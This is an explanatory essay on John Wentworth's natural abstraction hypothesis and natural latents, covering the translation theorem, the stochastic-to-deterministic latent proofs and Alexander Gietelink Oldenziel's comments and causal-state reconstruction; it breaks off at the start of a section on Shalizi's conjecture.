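# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and John Wentworth on natural abstractions

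## What Wentworth claims, and who is answering him

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows compact summaries of its details, and that a wide range of minds will converge on the same summaries. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who publishes mainly on the forum LessWrong, has developed the idea over several years, lately with David Lorell as co-author. Part of the motive is practical. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, and people want things like a happy family, which nobody can specify atom by atom. Alignment gets easier if an AI system forms roughly the concept of a family that people have.

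Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a mathematician who now runs the alignment organisation Iliad, has answered Wentworth in forum comments and in notes that rebuild part of the mathematics on different foundations.

### The hypothesis and its two parts

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) argue that creatures with different goals might still end up with the same concepts because most of the detail in the world never reaches them in a form they could use. Their example is a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each hair on the cat's body, because noise soon washes out any effect a single hair has. But it needs the cat's position and direction of movement, and so does a dog chasing the cat or a person trying to pick it up.

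They also separate two claims that readers of Wentworth tend to treat as one. The first, about minds, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second, about mathematics, is that those abstractions are redundant information, meaning information found in many parts of the world. Either claim could be true without the other. Minds might share concepts only because they share a language or a training set, and a quantity might be repeated all over the world without any mind tracking it.

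The evidence for convergence is decent but mixed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already picked out most of the likely meanings. Engineers can also merge separately trained neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. However, Chan, Lang and Jenner cite work in which separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently, and in which small networks learned different representations of the same mathematical task despite having the same architecture and seeing the data in the same order. This evidence has little bearing on the mathematical claim, which requires a definition of redundant information. Wentworth's current candidate is the natural latent.

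### Gietelink Oldenziel, Timaeus and Iliad

Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London when Timaeus launched in 2023, and he handled its strategy and outreach. Timaeus is a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn, to AI safety. In *Announcing ILIAD*, posted in June 2024, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited more than a hundred researchers to a conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley that August and September. The programme covered singular learning theory, agent foundations (the mathematics of agents and their goals) and computational mechanics (James Crutchfield's theory of optimal prediction). Wentworth and Crutchfield were both listed as speakers. A second conference, ODYSSEY, followed in 2025, and a third, AENEID, in 2026.

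Iliad has also been a permanent organisation since May 2025. By August 2026 it had 15 to 20 full-time staff, with Gietelink Oldenziel as executive director. It runs a four-week course and a research fellowship as well as the conferences, and is incubating an academic journal.

Gietelink Oldenziel's own research writing is harder to find. On his LessWrong profile, he directs readers to his "short-forms", running threads of brief notes, for most of what he has written. Many of the full posts there are announcements. His views on Wentworth's work therefore appear largely in brief, passing remarks, which deserve less weight than a worked proof.

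The two men also have an institutional connection. Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in forum posts, and first wrote them up as a paper for the proceedings of the 2024 ILIAD conference. They replaced that paper in 2025 with *Natural Latents*, and in its forum version they call the earlier one "mediocre".

### Mediation and redundancy

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, two tosses have two, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains about A when you know B. Mutual information, I(A; B), is the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, so I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B). Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, when you already know the third, learning one doesn't help you guess the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability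 go together, but most of the link disappears once you know each child's age.

Someone has three cards, X1, X2 and X3. They toss a fair coin once and write the result on all three. Then they toss a separate fair coin for each card and write the result only on that card. Each card holds two bits, one shared and one private. Together the cards hold four bits, not six, because the shared bit is the same on all three.

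A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell write it as Λ and call it a natural latent when it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the observed variables are independent of each other given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from any one of the observed variables, so that H(Λ | Xi) = 0 for every i.

The shared bit meets both conditions. Once you know it, only the private tosses are left, and they are independent. You can also read it off any card. A latent that never varies is redundant, but it explains none of the overlap between the cards, and its mediation error is two bits. The whole content of X1 mediates, since it includes the shared bit, but it isn't redundant because you can't recover X1's private toss from X2. The shared bit contains enough information to mediate, but not too much to be redundant.

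A weaker form of redundancy requires only that Λ be recoverable when any one of the observed variables is missing. With two variables, the weak and strong forms are the same, because dropping one variable leaves only the other. With three, they can differ. Suppose two cards each show the result of an independent coin toss, and a third shows whether the two results match. Any two cards reveal both tosses, but no single card does. The pair of tosses is therefore a natural latent in the weak sense but not in the strong sense, which is the one the 2025 paper uses.

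Real cases satisfy mediation and redundancy only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, a gas at thermal equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent. They measure the failure of mediation by a divergence between probability distributions and the failure of redundancy by leftover entropy, and they track these errors through their proofs.

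Natural latents are not guaranteed to exist. With two variables, an exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 and the variables are independent given that common value. Many distributions don't meet this condition.

### The translation theorem

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned to make the same predictions about X1 and X2. Their internal models may still look nothing alike. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers?

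In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell answered that she can be sure if and only if her latent is natural, whether or not Bob's is. They assume that the agents agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the observations into X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2.

In the exact case the argument is short. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can compute it from X1 alone or from X2 alone and get the same value. Fix any value of Bob's latent. X1 and X2 are now independent, because his latent mediates, and so Alice's two computations are independent as well. But they always agree, and two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary. Each value of Bob's latent therefore settles the value of Alice's. When the conditions hold only roughly, the errors add up:

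H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ_Bob) + H(Λ_Alice | X1) + H(Λ_Alice | X2)

The converse has an even shorter proof. Bob can use X1 as his latent, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, and he can use X2 for the same reason. For Alice's guarantee to cover every choice Bob could make, her latent must be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X1 and also a function of X2.

If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's, and the two latents carry the same information. In the card example, Bob might model the world with the shared bit and many other things, and Alice would still find her bit in his model.

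This is a real result about concepts, but it assumes that the agents already agree on predictions and on what the parts of the world are, and it applies only where a natural latent exists. Whether brains and neural networks meet those conditions is an empirical question. So the theorem supports the mathematical half of the hypothesis, that different minds could share redundant information, more than the claim that they do share it.

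### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The definition above is deterministic, so anyone who sees X1 can work out Λ. Wentworth and Lorell began with a looser, stochastic definition. Λ must still mediate, but redundancy now requires only that someone who has seen X1 learns nothing more about Λ from X2, even if they remain quite unsure what Λ is. Formally, I(Λ; X2 | X1) = 0, and the same holds with X1 and X2 swapped.

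Suppose Alice's latent combines the shared bit on the cards with the result of a coin she tossed in another room. It passes the looser test because the cards carry no information about the toss. It fails the strict one because looking at any card still leaves one bit of uncertainty. Bob can't translate this latent, since nothing in his model corresponds to Alice's coin. This was the weakness of the proceedings paper, Wentworth's *Natural Latents* for ILIAD, which guaranteed only that Alice's latent would be independent of the observations given Bob's, not that Bob could work out its value.

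In this example, the obvious fix is to discard the extra coin. The same fix always works when the conditions hold exactly, so a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does. The approximate case is much less clear. On LessWrong, Harwood imagined 32 coins of graded bias, each with a five-digit binary label that gives its bias. Someone picks a coin and tosses it 200 times, then 200 times more. The label mediates between the two batches, but the tosses determine only its leading digits, so Harwood proposed keeping the first digit and discarding the rest as noise. He had not done the calculation. Two batches from a coin known only to favour tails are still strongly correlated, so each discarded digit improves redundancy but worsens mediation. The question is whether some compromise always keeps the error within a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's error.

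In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof, and that August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They first resampled the latent, replacing it with a new one drawn at random from the old latent's distribution conditional on one observed variable. One redundancy condition then holds perfectly, and an earlier post had argued that the other error grows by a small factor at most. Next they improved the latent until no error could shrink without another growing, and merged any of its values that led to the same predictions. The resulting latent was deterministic, with errors at most nine times as large. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result, and they rewrote the proceedings paper because of it.

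Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. Instead they worked through the published proof, and after about 20 hours they found a flaw in the resampling step, which Gillen reported in a comment under the post that introduced that step. The argument relied on an approximation that is accurate only when two probability distributions are close together, and the construction did not keep them close. In their first counterexample, the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they found cases in which it grows without limit.

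The translation theorem still holds, since it doesn't depend on resampling. But Wentworth and Lorell no longer have their reason for thinking that they lose no generality by considering only deterministic latents.

Harwood and Gillen (2026) then tried another way to prove the claim in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They started from three latents that are available for any pair of variables: a constant, a copy of X1, and a copy of X2. The best of these has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1). The claim would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that number. A commenter showed that this can't work in general, using an example equivalent to two of the cards above. All three quantities equal one bit there, yet the shared bit is a natural latent with no error. Harwood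 and Gillen's numerical searches gave the claim more support. For two binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one, and for three-valued variables the worst reliable ratios were around 1.79. They still believed the claim but had no good leads on a general proof, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one "in the next year or two".

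Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell (2026) announced in *Redux* a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof took about a month of work with large language models. Lorell proved that, for any two observed variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Another forum user had independently written the conjecture out in Lean before the announcement, and Lorell's proof settles that version too. In the comments, contributors cut the constant to 698 and then to 96. One of them also extended the result to any number of observed variables, for both weak and strong redundancy, with a bound that depends on the number of variables.

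The true constant for two variables must be at least 1.948, a little above anything Harwood and Gillen had found in their searches. The gap between 1.948 and 96 matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 2 would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.02 bits, which is excellent. A factor of 96 guarantees only 0.96 bits, which is about the error you could get with two of the cards above by ignoring the shared coin.

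The claim would be false if it required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and let only the redundancy error grow, by a bounded factor. For example, let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a noisy copy of it, and let the stochastic latent reveal X1 on rare, randomly chosen occasions and otherwise stay blank. This latent mediates very slightly better than a constant does and has very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal X1 only occasionally, so matching that slight improvement requires a much larger redundancy error, and the ratio of the two redundancy errors has no upper limit. Lorell's theorem still holds because it bounds the sum of the errors, so a little more of one kind can be offset by less of another.

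The proof is also unreadable, as Lorell cheerfully admits, and it gives no practical method for finding the deterministic latent whose existence it establishes. He hopes for a shorter proof that would provide one. The contributor who extended the theorem to more variables doubts that it matters much to the wider programme, though Wentworth and Lorell expected more of it in 2025.

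## His comments on Wentworth's posts: agreement and reservations

Gietelink Oldenziel's comments on Wentworth's posts show his attitude to the ideas but don't amount to a worked-out position on natural abstractions.

### Searching the map or the territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, published no later than September 2021, Wentworth sorts optimisers by what they search over. A thermostat or a heat-seeking missile acts directly on the world and responds to what happens. Google Maps searches a model of the roads, so it can reject routes without anyone driving them.

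Suppose you have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. You could compare the rocks with the reference on a balance one at a time, discard any that are heavier, and keep the heaviest of the rest as you go. Or you could weigh every rock on a scale, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers. You'd then have to find the chosen rock in the pile, which is hard if you didn't label the rocks.

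The map takes more work at first, but you can reuse it. With 1,000 rocks, the balance method needs up to 2,000 comparisons, and you have to start over if someone changes the reference weight. One reader suggested sorting the rocks first. That takes around 10,000 comparisons, but then you can place any new reference weight in about ten, so sorting needs fewer comparisons overall after half a dozen tasks. But a map also adds new sources of error, such as a drifting scale or a mistyped number.

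Wentworth suggests that this is why a planner seems more like an agent than a thermostat does. A good map helps with tasks its maker didn't have in mind. But someone still has to decide what goes in the map, and as another reader pointed out, a list of rocks' weights won't help you find the most beautiful one. The natural abstraction hypothesis can be read as an answer to that problem: some summaries are worth recording for almost any purpose.

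Gietelink Oldenziel thanked Wentworth for a "novel and profound distinction" but gave no reasons. Other readers had doubts. One argued that a map is itself a physical thing in the world, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. That's true, but the difference matters in practice because you can gather and store information before you know the task. The distinction's novelty is more debatable, since Wentworth was reworking an earlier one between "selection" and "control", and one commenter had already written about something similar.

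### Distributed systems and concurrency

In a later post, *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth argues against picturing every agent as a single store of beliefs that takes in observations, updates and then acts. In his example, a group of friends all want to watch the same film. He checks Netflix while a friend looks through their parents' DVDs. The friend finds nothing and, not knowing about the first search, checks Netflix too. A single Bayesian reasoner wouldn't check twice unless it forgot the first result, but when people are slow to reach each other, duplicating a search may be quicker than coordinating. Each friend does whatever best serves the shared goal given the information they have, and Wentworth calls the group a distributed Bayesian agent.

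Abstraction is relevant because distant decision-makers rarely need each other's details. If a factory in Shenzhen spends ten cents more on each item, a cashier in upstate New York has to charge about ten cents more, but doesn't need to know what changed on the assembly line. Wentworth connects this to his Telephone Theorem, under which distant parts of a large system affect each other only through fairly compact summaries.

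A reader asked whether "distributed" was just an intuitive picture, or whether the theory of distributed systems in computer science could be useful here. Gietelink Oldenziel gave "a guarded yes". He wrote that the world and our efforts to make sense of it are "fundamentally concurrent", but that the correct theory of concurrency is "as of yet not fully constructed".

Two events are concurrent when neither depends on the other, so their order isn't fixed. One formalism he named for describing such events is the Petri net. Noll and Thiemann's *Concurrency Theory* (2025), a lecture course at the University of Freiburg, defines one as a set of places, a set of transitions, and arrows between places and transitions. Places hold tokens. A transition can happen when every place with an arrow into it has a token. When it does, it uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places its arrows lead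 to.

The net for the film starts with one token in a place called "Wentworth ready" and one in "friend ready". The transition "check Netflix" uses the first token, and "check the DVDs" uses the second. Each puts a new token in its own "finished" place, and a third transition, "compare notes", needs both new tokens. So comparing notes has to come last, but the net doesn't fix the order of the two searches.

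An interleaving account of the two searches lists their possible orders, with Netflix first or the DVDs first, while a "true concurrency" account has a single history in which the searches have no order. The choice hardly matters for two searches, but ten independent searches have 3,628,800 possible orders, with no meaningful differences between them.

Gietelink Oldenziel also listed the pi calculus, transition systems and event structures. *Petri Nets and Other Models of Concurrency*, by Nielsen and Sassone, uses category theory to relate Petri nets to several of the others. With several formalisms already available, he wanted the correct theory, combined with decision theory under uncertainty, and he thought the combination would be "very powerful". He also said that he wanted to understand the existing frameworks better himself, so his suggestion about where to look shouldn't be given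 the weight of a specialist's verdict.

He didn't spell out what follows for abstraction, but the connection is fairly clear. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent relative to a fixed set of parts, X1 and X2. They often describe such parts with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of arrows between variables. A Bayes net can leave two variables unordered, so it can handle the two searches, but its variables and arrows are fixed in advance. If the friend will skip Netflix when a text message arrives in time, the order of two events decides whether a third happens. A Bayes net can represent this with added variables for arrival times, but it gets clumsy, and theories of concurrency exist for this sort of case. A general account of the summaries that pass between parts of a system needs a way to specify those parts when the system keeps rearranging itself.

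Wentworth seems to have agreed, up to a point. In what is evidently his reply to the same question, he endorses the view of "Self-Embedded Agent", apparently Gietelink Oldenziel's username at the time, that people have yet to discover some powerful ways of thinking about distributed computation. But he adds that most researchers probably shouldn't spend time looking for them. He thinks they should instead learn the core ideas that distributed models share, which they can pick up from Bayes nets or practical programming.

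### Bayes nets as functors

A Bayes net is usually used to specify a probability distribution. In a standard example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Both affect whether the pavement is wet, which affects whether it's slippery. To fully specify the distribution, you also need a table of each variable's probabilities given the variables with arrows into it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, instead take the distribution as given and treat each diagram as a claim about it. The conditions for a stochastic natural latent are such claims. Mediation is the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, and redundancy is the pair of diagrams X2 → X1 → Λ and X1 → X2 → Λ. The post gives rules for deriving new diagrams from old ones. For example, if each of three dice is independent of the other two taken together, then all three are independent.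 If the three starting claims hold only approximately, with errors ε1, ε2 and ε3, the conclusion holds with an error of at most ε1 + ε2 + ε3.

Around December 2024 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the post and asked whether category theory could explain the rules. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that, from what people had told him, a Bayes net was "just" a functor from a free Cartesian category to a category of Markov kernels or probability spaces.

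A category consists of objects and arrows that you can chain together, and a functor translates one category into another in a way that respects the chaining. Here the first category describes only the wiring. It contains boxes such as "season in, rain out" and everything you can build by connecting them, but no numbers. The arrows of the second category are Markov kernels, rules that turn each input into a probability distribution over outputs. The functor gives each wire a set of possible values and each box a probability table, and it gives two connected boxes the table you would get by combining theirs.

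What he had heard is nearly right. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) identifies causal Bayes nets with functors of this kind, but the wiring is in a Markov category, not a Cartesian one. In a Cartesian category, running a process and copying the result is the same as copying the input and running the process twice. That isn't true of random processes. If you toss a coin once and write the result on two cards, the cards match, but if you toss it again for the second card, they match only half the time. A Markov category allows copying without requiring these two procedures to be equal.

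Drawing things this way also makes conditional independence visible. As *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) explains, a diagram makes two variables independent given a third if cutting the third variable's wires disconnects the other two. When Λ mediates, cutting its wires disconnects X1 from X2.

Kosoy thought that the functor description "seems right" but wanted to know whether it leads to the rules. Do they hold in every Markov category, as consequences of equalities between diagrams? For the dice, they do. Call the three rolls A, B and C. The first two assumptions are:

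P(A, B, C) = P(A) P(B, C)

P(A, B, C) = P(B) P(A, C)

If you discard A from the second line, you get P(B, C) = P(B) P(C). Substituting that into the first line shows that all three dice are independent. Both steps are valid in any Markov category. The argument doesn't need the third assumption.

In spring 2025 Lorxus, a mathematician and alignment researcher who had started this work the previous summer, reported deriving the same rule. Lorxus also found another rule, Factorization Transfer, nearly trivial in categorical terms, but doubted that the Frankenstein and Stitching rules, which combine two diagrams, would follow in the same way. Kosoy warned that some rules might hold for ordinary Bayes nets but fail in the more abstract setting.

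Lorxus may have been too pessimistic about the Frankenstein rule. The rule takes two diagrams compatible with the same ordering of the variables and lets you choose each variable's incoming arrows from either one. Each diagram amounts to one condition per variable: given the variables with arrows into it, the variable is independent of all other earlier variables. A distribution that satisfies both diagrams meets both sets of conditions, so it also meets any mixture of them. *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* uses this variable-by-variable criterion in a categorical setting, and the exact Frankenstein rule should hold wherever the criterion is valid.

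Approximation is harder, because a Markov category by itself can show whether two diagrams are equal but not how far apart they are. Wentworth proved a theorem in the comments that helps with part of this. If one diagram exactly implies another, then any distribution that roughly satisfies the first satisfies the second at least as well. But the theorem starts from a single diagram, and the rules for dice, Frankenstein and Stitching all combine several.

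Nobody seems to have published a full derivation. One would be useful because a single proof about Markov categories can cover discrete, Gaussian and other continuous variables.

### Agent foundations as a field

Gietelink Oldenziel is blunter about the field as a whole. In early comments, he described himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train" and wondered why so little happened outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most associated with this research, when money was supposedly almost limitless. He suggested that MIRI's atmosphere was somewhat anti-academic, and that MIRI believed it already had the smartest people and didn't want to spend time teaching newcomers. These were guesses, and he invited someone from MIRI to reply. He also agreed that a better theory of agency, though meant to make AI safer, had a real chance of making it more capable.

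In November 2023 he discussed the field's future with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, though they didn't discuss Wentworth. Gietelink Oldenziel mainly argued that much scientific progress comes from "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. He said outsiders struggle to judge these groups, many of which are worthless. He estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of academic science is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad, and called that estimate conservative. He advised thinking like a venture capitalist and backing a wide range of highly specific bets. He also thought young alignment researchers were wasting much of their talent on "reinventing the wheel".

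One commenter worried that the dialogue overemphasised working backwards from particular alignment problems. The commenter argued that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday did open-ended work before they had their theories, and that nobody yet knows what the basic concepts of agency are. This is a reasonable defence of research like Wentworth's, which is largely a search for basic concepts.

*Crystal Healing*, a post that Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote in June 2023, comes closer to Wentworth's own subjects. It concerns how agents with incomplete preferences, who have no settled ranking of some options, might come to maximise expected utility. An opening note says that Wentworth discusses similar ideas but that the authors drafted theirs before his post came out, so it isn't a reply to him.

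The complaint about reinventing the wheel fits Gietelink Oldenziel's replies to Wentworth on concurrency and Bayes nets, where he points to existing mathematics. But he never accuses Wentworth of reinventing anything, and he doesn't assume that academics had the ideas first. In another exchange, he understood David Reber to be saying that academic research had already subsumed finite factored sets, an approach to causality that came out of alignment research. Gietelink Oldenziel skimmed the survey Reber had linked, found nothing that seemed to go beyond the usual account of causality, and asked for a specific page. Reber answered that the two approaches were distinct but addressed the same question, and that people working on finite factored sets were unlikely to add much unless they knew the academic literature.

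## His note rebuilding natural latents from causal states

In a short-form note titled "Latent abstractions Bootlegged", Gietelink Oldenziel rebuilds natural latents from causal states, the basic objects of computational mechanics. The note consists of about a page of definitions and claims without proofs, and he marks his doubts with question marks and square brackets. Most of the claims are fairly easy to check, and several are sounder than he expected.

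### Weak and strong latents

He starts with variables X1, ..., Xn. A latent Λ is a weak natural latent if the variables are independent given Λ and, for every i,

p(Λ | all the variables except Xi) = p(Λ | all the variables)

So leaving out one variable never changes what you believe about Λ. For a strong natural latent, he requires p(Λ | Xi) = p(Λ | X1, ..., Xn), which means you learn as much about Λ from any single variable as from all of them.

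He labels the weak condition "reconstructability", then adds in brackets that it's more like a stability property and that he might have written it down wrong. He wrote it down correctly, and Wentworth and Lorell use approximate versions of the same two conditions in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Their example of the weak one is a biased die, whose bias you can estimate about as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. To get from the weak condition to the strong one, they split the 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500 and treat each batch as a single variable.

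He's right that "reconstructability" is the wrong word, though. Like Wentworth and Lorell's stochastic definition, his conditions allow latents that you can't fully reconstruct, such as one that includes the result of a coin toss in another room. He needed a further condition to exclude these.

### The condition on noise

He proposed, with two question marks, that a latent is noiseless when

H(Λ) = H(X1, ..., Xn)

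Someone replied in the thread that this doesn't work. The three cards from earlier, which each carry one shared coin toss and one private toss, show why. The right latent is the shared bit, which has 1 bit of entropy, while the three cards together have 4, so his condition rejects it. His condition also accepts the kind of latent he wanted to exclude. Combining the shared bit with three coins tossed in another room gives a latent with 4 bits of entropy, three of them pure noise, and it meets both his definition of a strong natural latent and his condition on noise.

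One of the three alternatives in the reply was H(Λ) = I(X; Λ), where X stands for all the variables together. This holds exactly when H(Λ | X) = 0, so it is equivalent to another of the three, that Λ should be a deterministic function of X. The shared bit satisfies the equation, with 1 bit on each side. The version with three extra coins fails because it has 4 bits of entropy but only 1 bit of mutual information with the cards.

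The remaining alternative was to identify each value of Λ with the probabilities it implies for X. The three extra coins turn two values of Λ into 16, but eight imply one set of probabilities for the cards and the other eight another. Merging the values that imply the same probabilities leaves only the shared bit. The reply described this option as the most confusing at first but the most powerful, and noted that all three are equivalent once the other conditions for a natural latent hold.

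### Causal states without time

Computational mechanics also works by merging things that lead to the same predictions. Crutchfield (2017) states the rule in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future." Suppose a random process emits a string of 0s and 1s. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon machine, which is the smallest model that predicts the process as well as possible.

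Gietelink Oldenziel's version has no past or future. He takes two complete sets of values for X1, ..., Xn and asks what you would predict for each variable if you could see only the others. If both sets give the same prediction for every variable, they belong to the same causal state.

In the card example, if you hide one card and look at the other two, you know the shared bit on the hidden card, but its private toss is still 50–50. Your prediction therefore depends only on the shared bit, so the 16 possible sets of cards fall into two causal states, one for each value of that bit.

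Wentworth and Lorell's resampling method also starts from each variable's distribution given all the others. They replace each variable with a fresh random draw from that distribution and use the resampled variables as the latent. Two sets of values give the same probabilities for the resampled variables exactly when they belong to the same causal state in Gietelink Oldenziel's sense. In the card example, his construction gives only the shared bit, while resampling also gives some fresh private tosses. But Wentworth and Lorell also derive error bounds, for three or more variables, while he treats only the exact case, in which predictions that differ even in the tenth decimal place belong to different causal states.

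He claims that his construction gives a noiseless natural latent, perhaps a strong one, and that noiseless weak latents are unique. He doesn't prove this, but there's a simple argument when the variables have finitely many values and the conditions hold exactly. If we list every set of values that can occur and link any two that differ in only one variable, the sets form islands with no links between them. The cards give two islands of eight, because changing a private toss alters only one card, while changing the shared bit alters all three.

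Now let Λ be any noiseless weak latent. You can work out its value with any one variable missing, so changing only one variable can't change it, and it must be constant across each island. Λ also mediates, meaning that the variables are independent given its value. Every combination of the values they can still take is therefore possible, and you can get from any combination to any other by changing one variable at a time. So each value of Λ covers just one island. Knowing Λ is the same as knowing which island you're on, so all noiseless weak latents carry the same information.

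When such a latent exists, the causal states are also the islands. Any n − 1 of the variables identify the island, and once you know the island, they add no information about the missing variable, so the predictions are the same everywhere on the island. Two different islands can't give every variable the same probabilities, because they would then contain the same sets of values.

So the construction finds the weak latent whenever one exists, but it doesn't always give a strong one. In the earlier example, where the cards show two separate tosses and whether they match, all four outcomes lead to different predictions. The causal state is therefore the pair of tosses, which is a natural latent only in the weak sense.

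He also states a minimality theorem, that any latent that mediates contains at least as much information about the variables as the natural latent, and a maximality theorem, that any redundant latent contains no more. He wasn't sure whether minimality holds for the variables jointly or just for each one separately. It holds jointly. The islands show why both theorems are true, because a latent that mediates must determine which island you're on, and a redundant one can't contain information about where on the island you are.

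### Do natural latents generalise causal states?

Gietelink Oldenziel remarks that natural latents are "generalizations of Crutchfield causal states (and epsilon machines)". Let X1 be the past of a process, X2 its future, and S the causal state. S mediates between the past and future because they are independent given S. S is also a function of the past, but it's a natural latent only if you can work it out from the future too, and Crutchfield's definition doesn't guarantee that.

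H(S) is the amount of information about the past that you need for the best possible predictions. I(past; future) is the amount that the past and future share. You might expect them to be equal, but you can need more than is shared. Shalizi (2003), in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks*, proves a general inequality between the two quantities, and for a single process his proof gives the size of the gap:

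H(S) − I(past; future) = H(S | future)

The causal state is a natural latent exactly when this gap is zero.

A process that alternates between 0 and 1, and is equally likely to be at either point in the cycle, has two causal states, one after a 0 and one after a 1. You therefore need 1 bit to predict it. You can work out the point in the cycle from the future as well as from the past, so the past and future share 1 bit. Here the causal state is a natural latent.

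The golden mean process never emits two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it's always 1. There are again two causal states, and the process is in the "after a 1" state two thirds of the time, so H(S) is 0.918 bits. If you can see only the future and it starts with a 0, the symbol before must have been a 1. If it starts with a 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the symbol before is equally likely to have been 0 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the state. H(S | future) is therefore 0.667 bits, and the past and future share only 0.252 bits.

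The golden mean process has no exact natural latent, so its causal state isn't one. Measured by total error, a constant latent, which ignores the past, is closer to being natural than the causal state, which is the best possible predictor. The constant latent has an error of 0.252 bits because it fails to mediate, while the causal state has an error of 0.667 bits because it fails to be redundant.

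His remark is too strong, because every process has causal states but many have no natural latent between past and future. When there is an exact one, it's the causal state. He does generalise the method of grouping pasts by their predictions, extending it to any number of variables in any arrangement.

In another note he says that the smallest model for predicting a process can be very different from the smallest model for working backwards. His construction, like natural latents, treats X1 and X2 alike, so when it's applied to a past and a future, it keeps what you need for prediction in both directions. For the golden mean process, that means the last symbol of the past and the first symbol of the future. In that other note he also warns that the information in the causal states is different from the information that past and future share. This difference causes the trouble with his remark,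 though he doesn't make the connection.

### Where the construction fails

One of the limits he names concerns jointly Gaussian variables whose covariance matrix has no "low-rank part", meaning that their correlations don't come from a few shared factors. In Wentworth and Lorell's test case for resampling, the correlations do come from a shared factor. They take 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's typical variation. The covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue and 23 small ones. The measurements are independent given the quantity. Dropping one measurement loses only 0.03 bits of information about the quantity, but keeping just one loses 2.14 bits, so the quantity is a good weak latent but a poor strong one.

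Gietelink Oldenziel says that the eigenvalues should be roughly equal in the bad case. This isn't quite the right test, because if they're exactly equal, the variables are independent and a constant is a perfect natural latent. The hard cases have substantial correlations spread over many factors, as in a long chain where each variable is closely related to the next.

Another limit is that generic distributions have no natural latent. For N yes-or-no variables whose probabilities follow no special pattern, every set of values leads to different predictions, so the causal state is a copy of all N variables. This copy trivially mediates between them, but you can't recover it when one variable is missing. All the sets of values form a single island, so the only candidate for a natural latent is a constant, which would work only if the variables were independent.

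The construction can also fail to mediate, which he doesn't mention. Suppose two people copy down the result of a coin toss, each with a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If you hide one copy, your prediction of it depends only on the original. If you hide the original, your prediction of it depends only on how many copies are heads. The causal state therefore consists of the original and the number of copies that are heads. When exactly one copy is heads, you can infer either copy from the other, so the copies aren't independent given the causal state.

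In another example, he takes a row of buckets and puts each message into two neighbouring ones. The latent has to contain every message, so it gets very large. But if you merge each pair of buckets into one, the merged buckets are independent and the latent doesn't have to contain anything. So how much a natural latent contains can depend entirely on how you divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem avoids this by assuming that both agents divide it in the same way.

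Directly below this, he added an edit saying that Sam Eisenstat, whose own theory of latent variables is the subject of the post *Condensation*, had told him that "this doesn't work" because the construction fails the stability criterion. The correction makes more sense as a retreat from his broader claim that causal states always yield a natural latent than as a withdrawal of the buckets. The buckets still meet his weak condition, since if one goes missing its neighbour holds the message, and fail only the strong one. He also goes straight on to say that noiseless natural latents might not always exist, and gives the generic distribution as his reason.

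### Local causal states and Shalizi's conjecture

The note where he discusses prediction in both directions is about Shalizi's paper. He found the paper's main idea so simple and elegant that he was surprised he had never seen it before.

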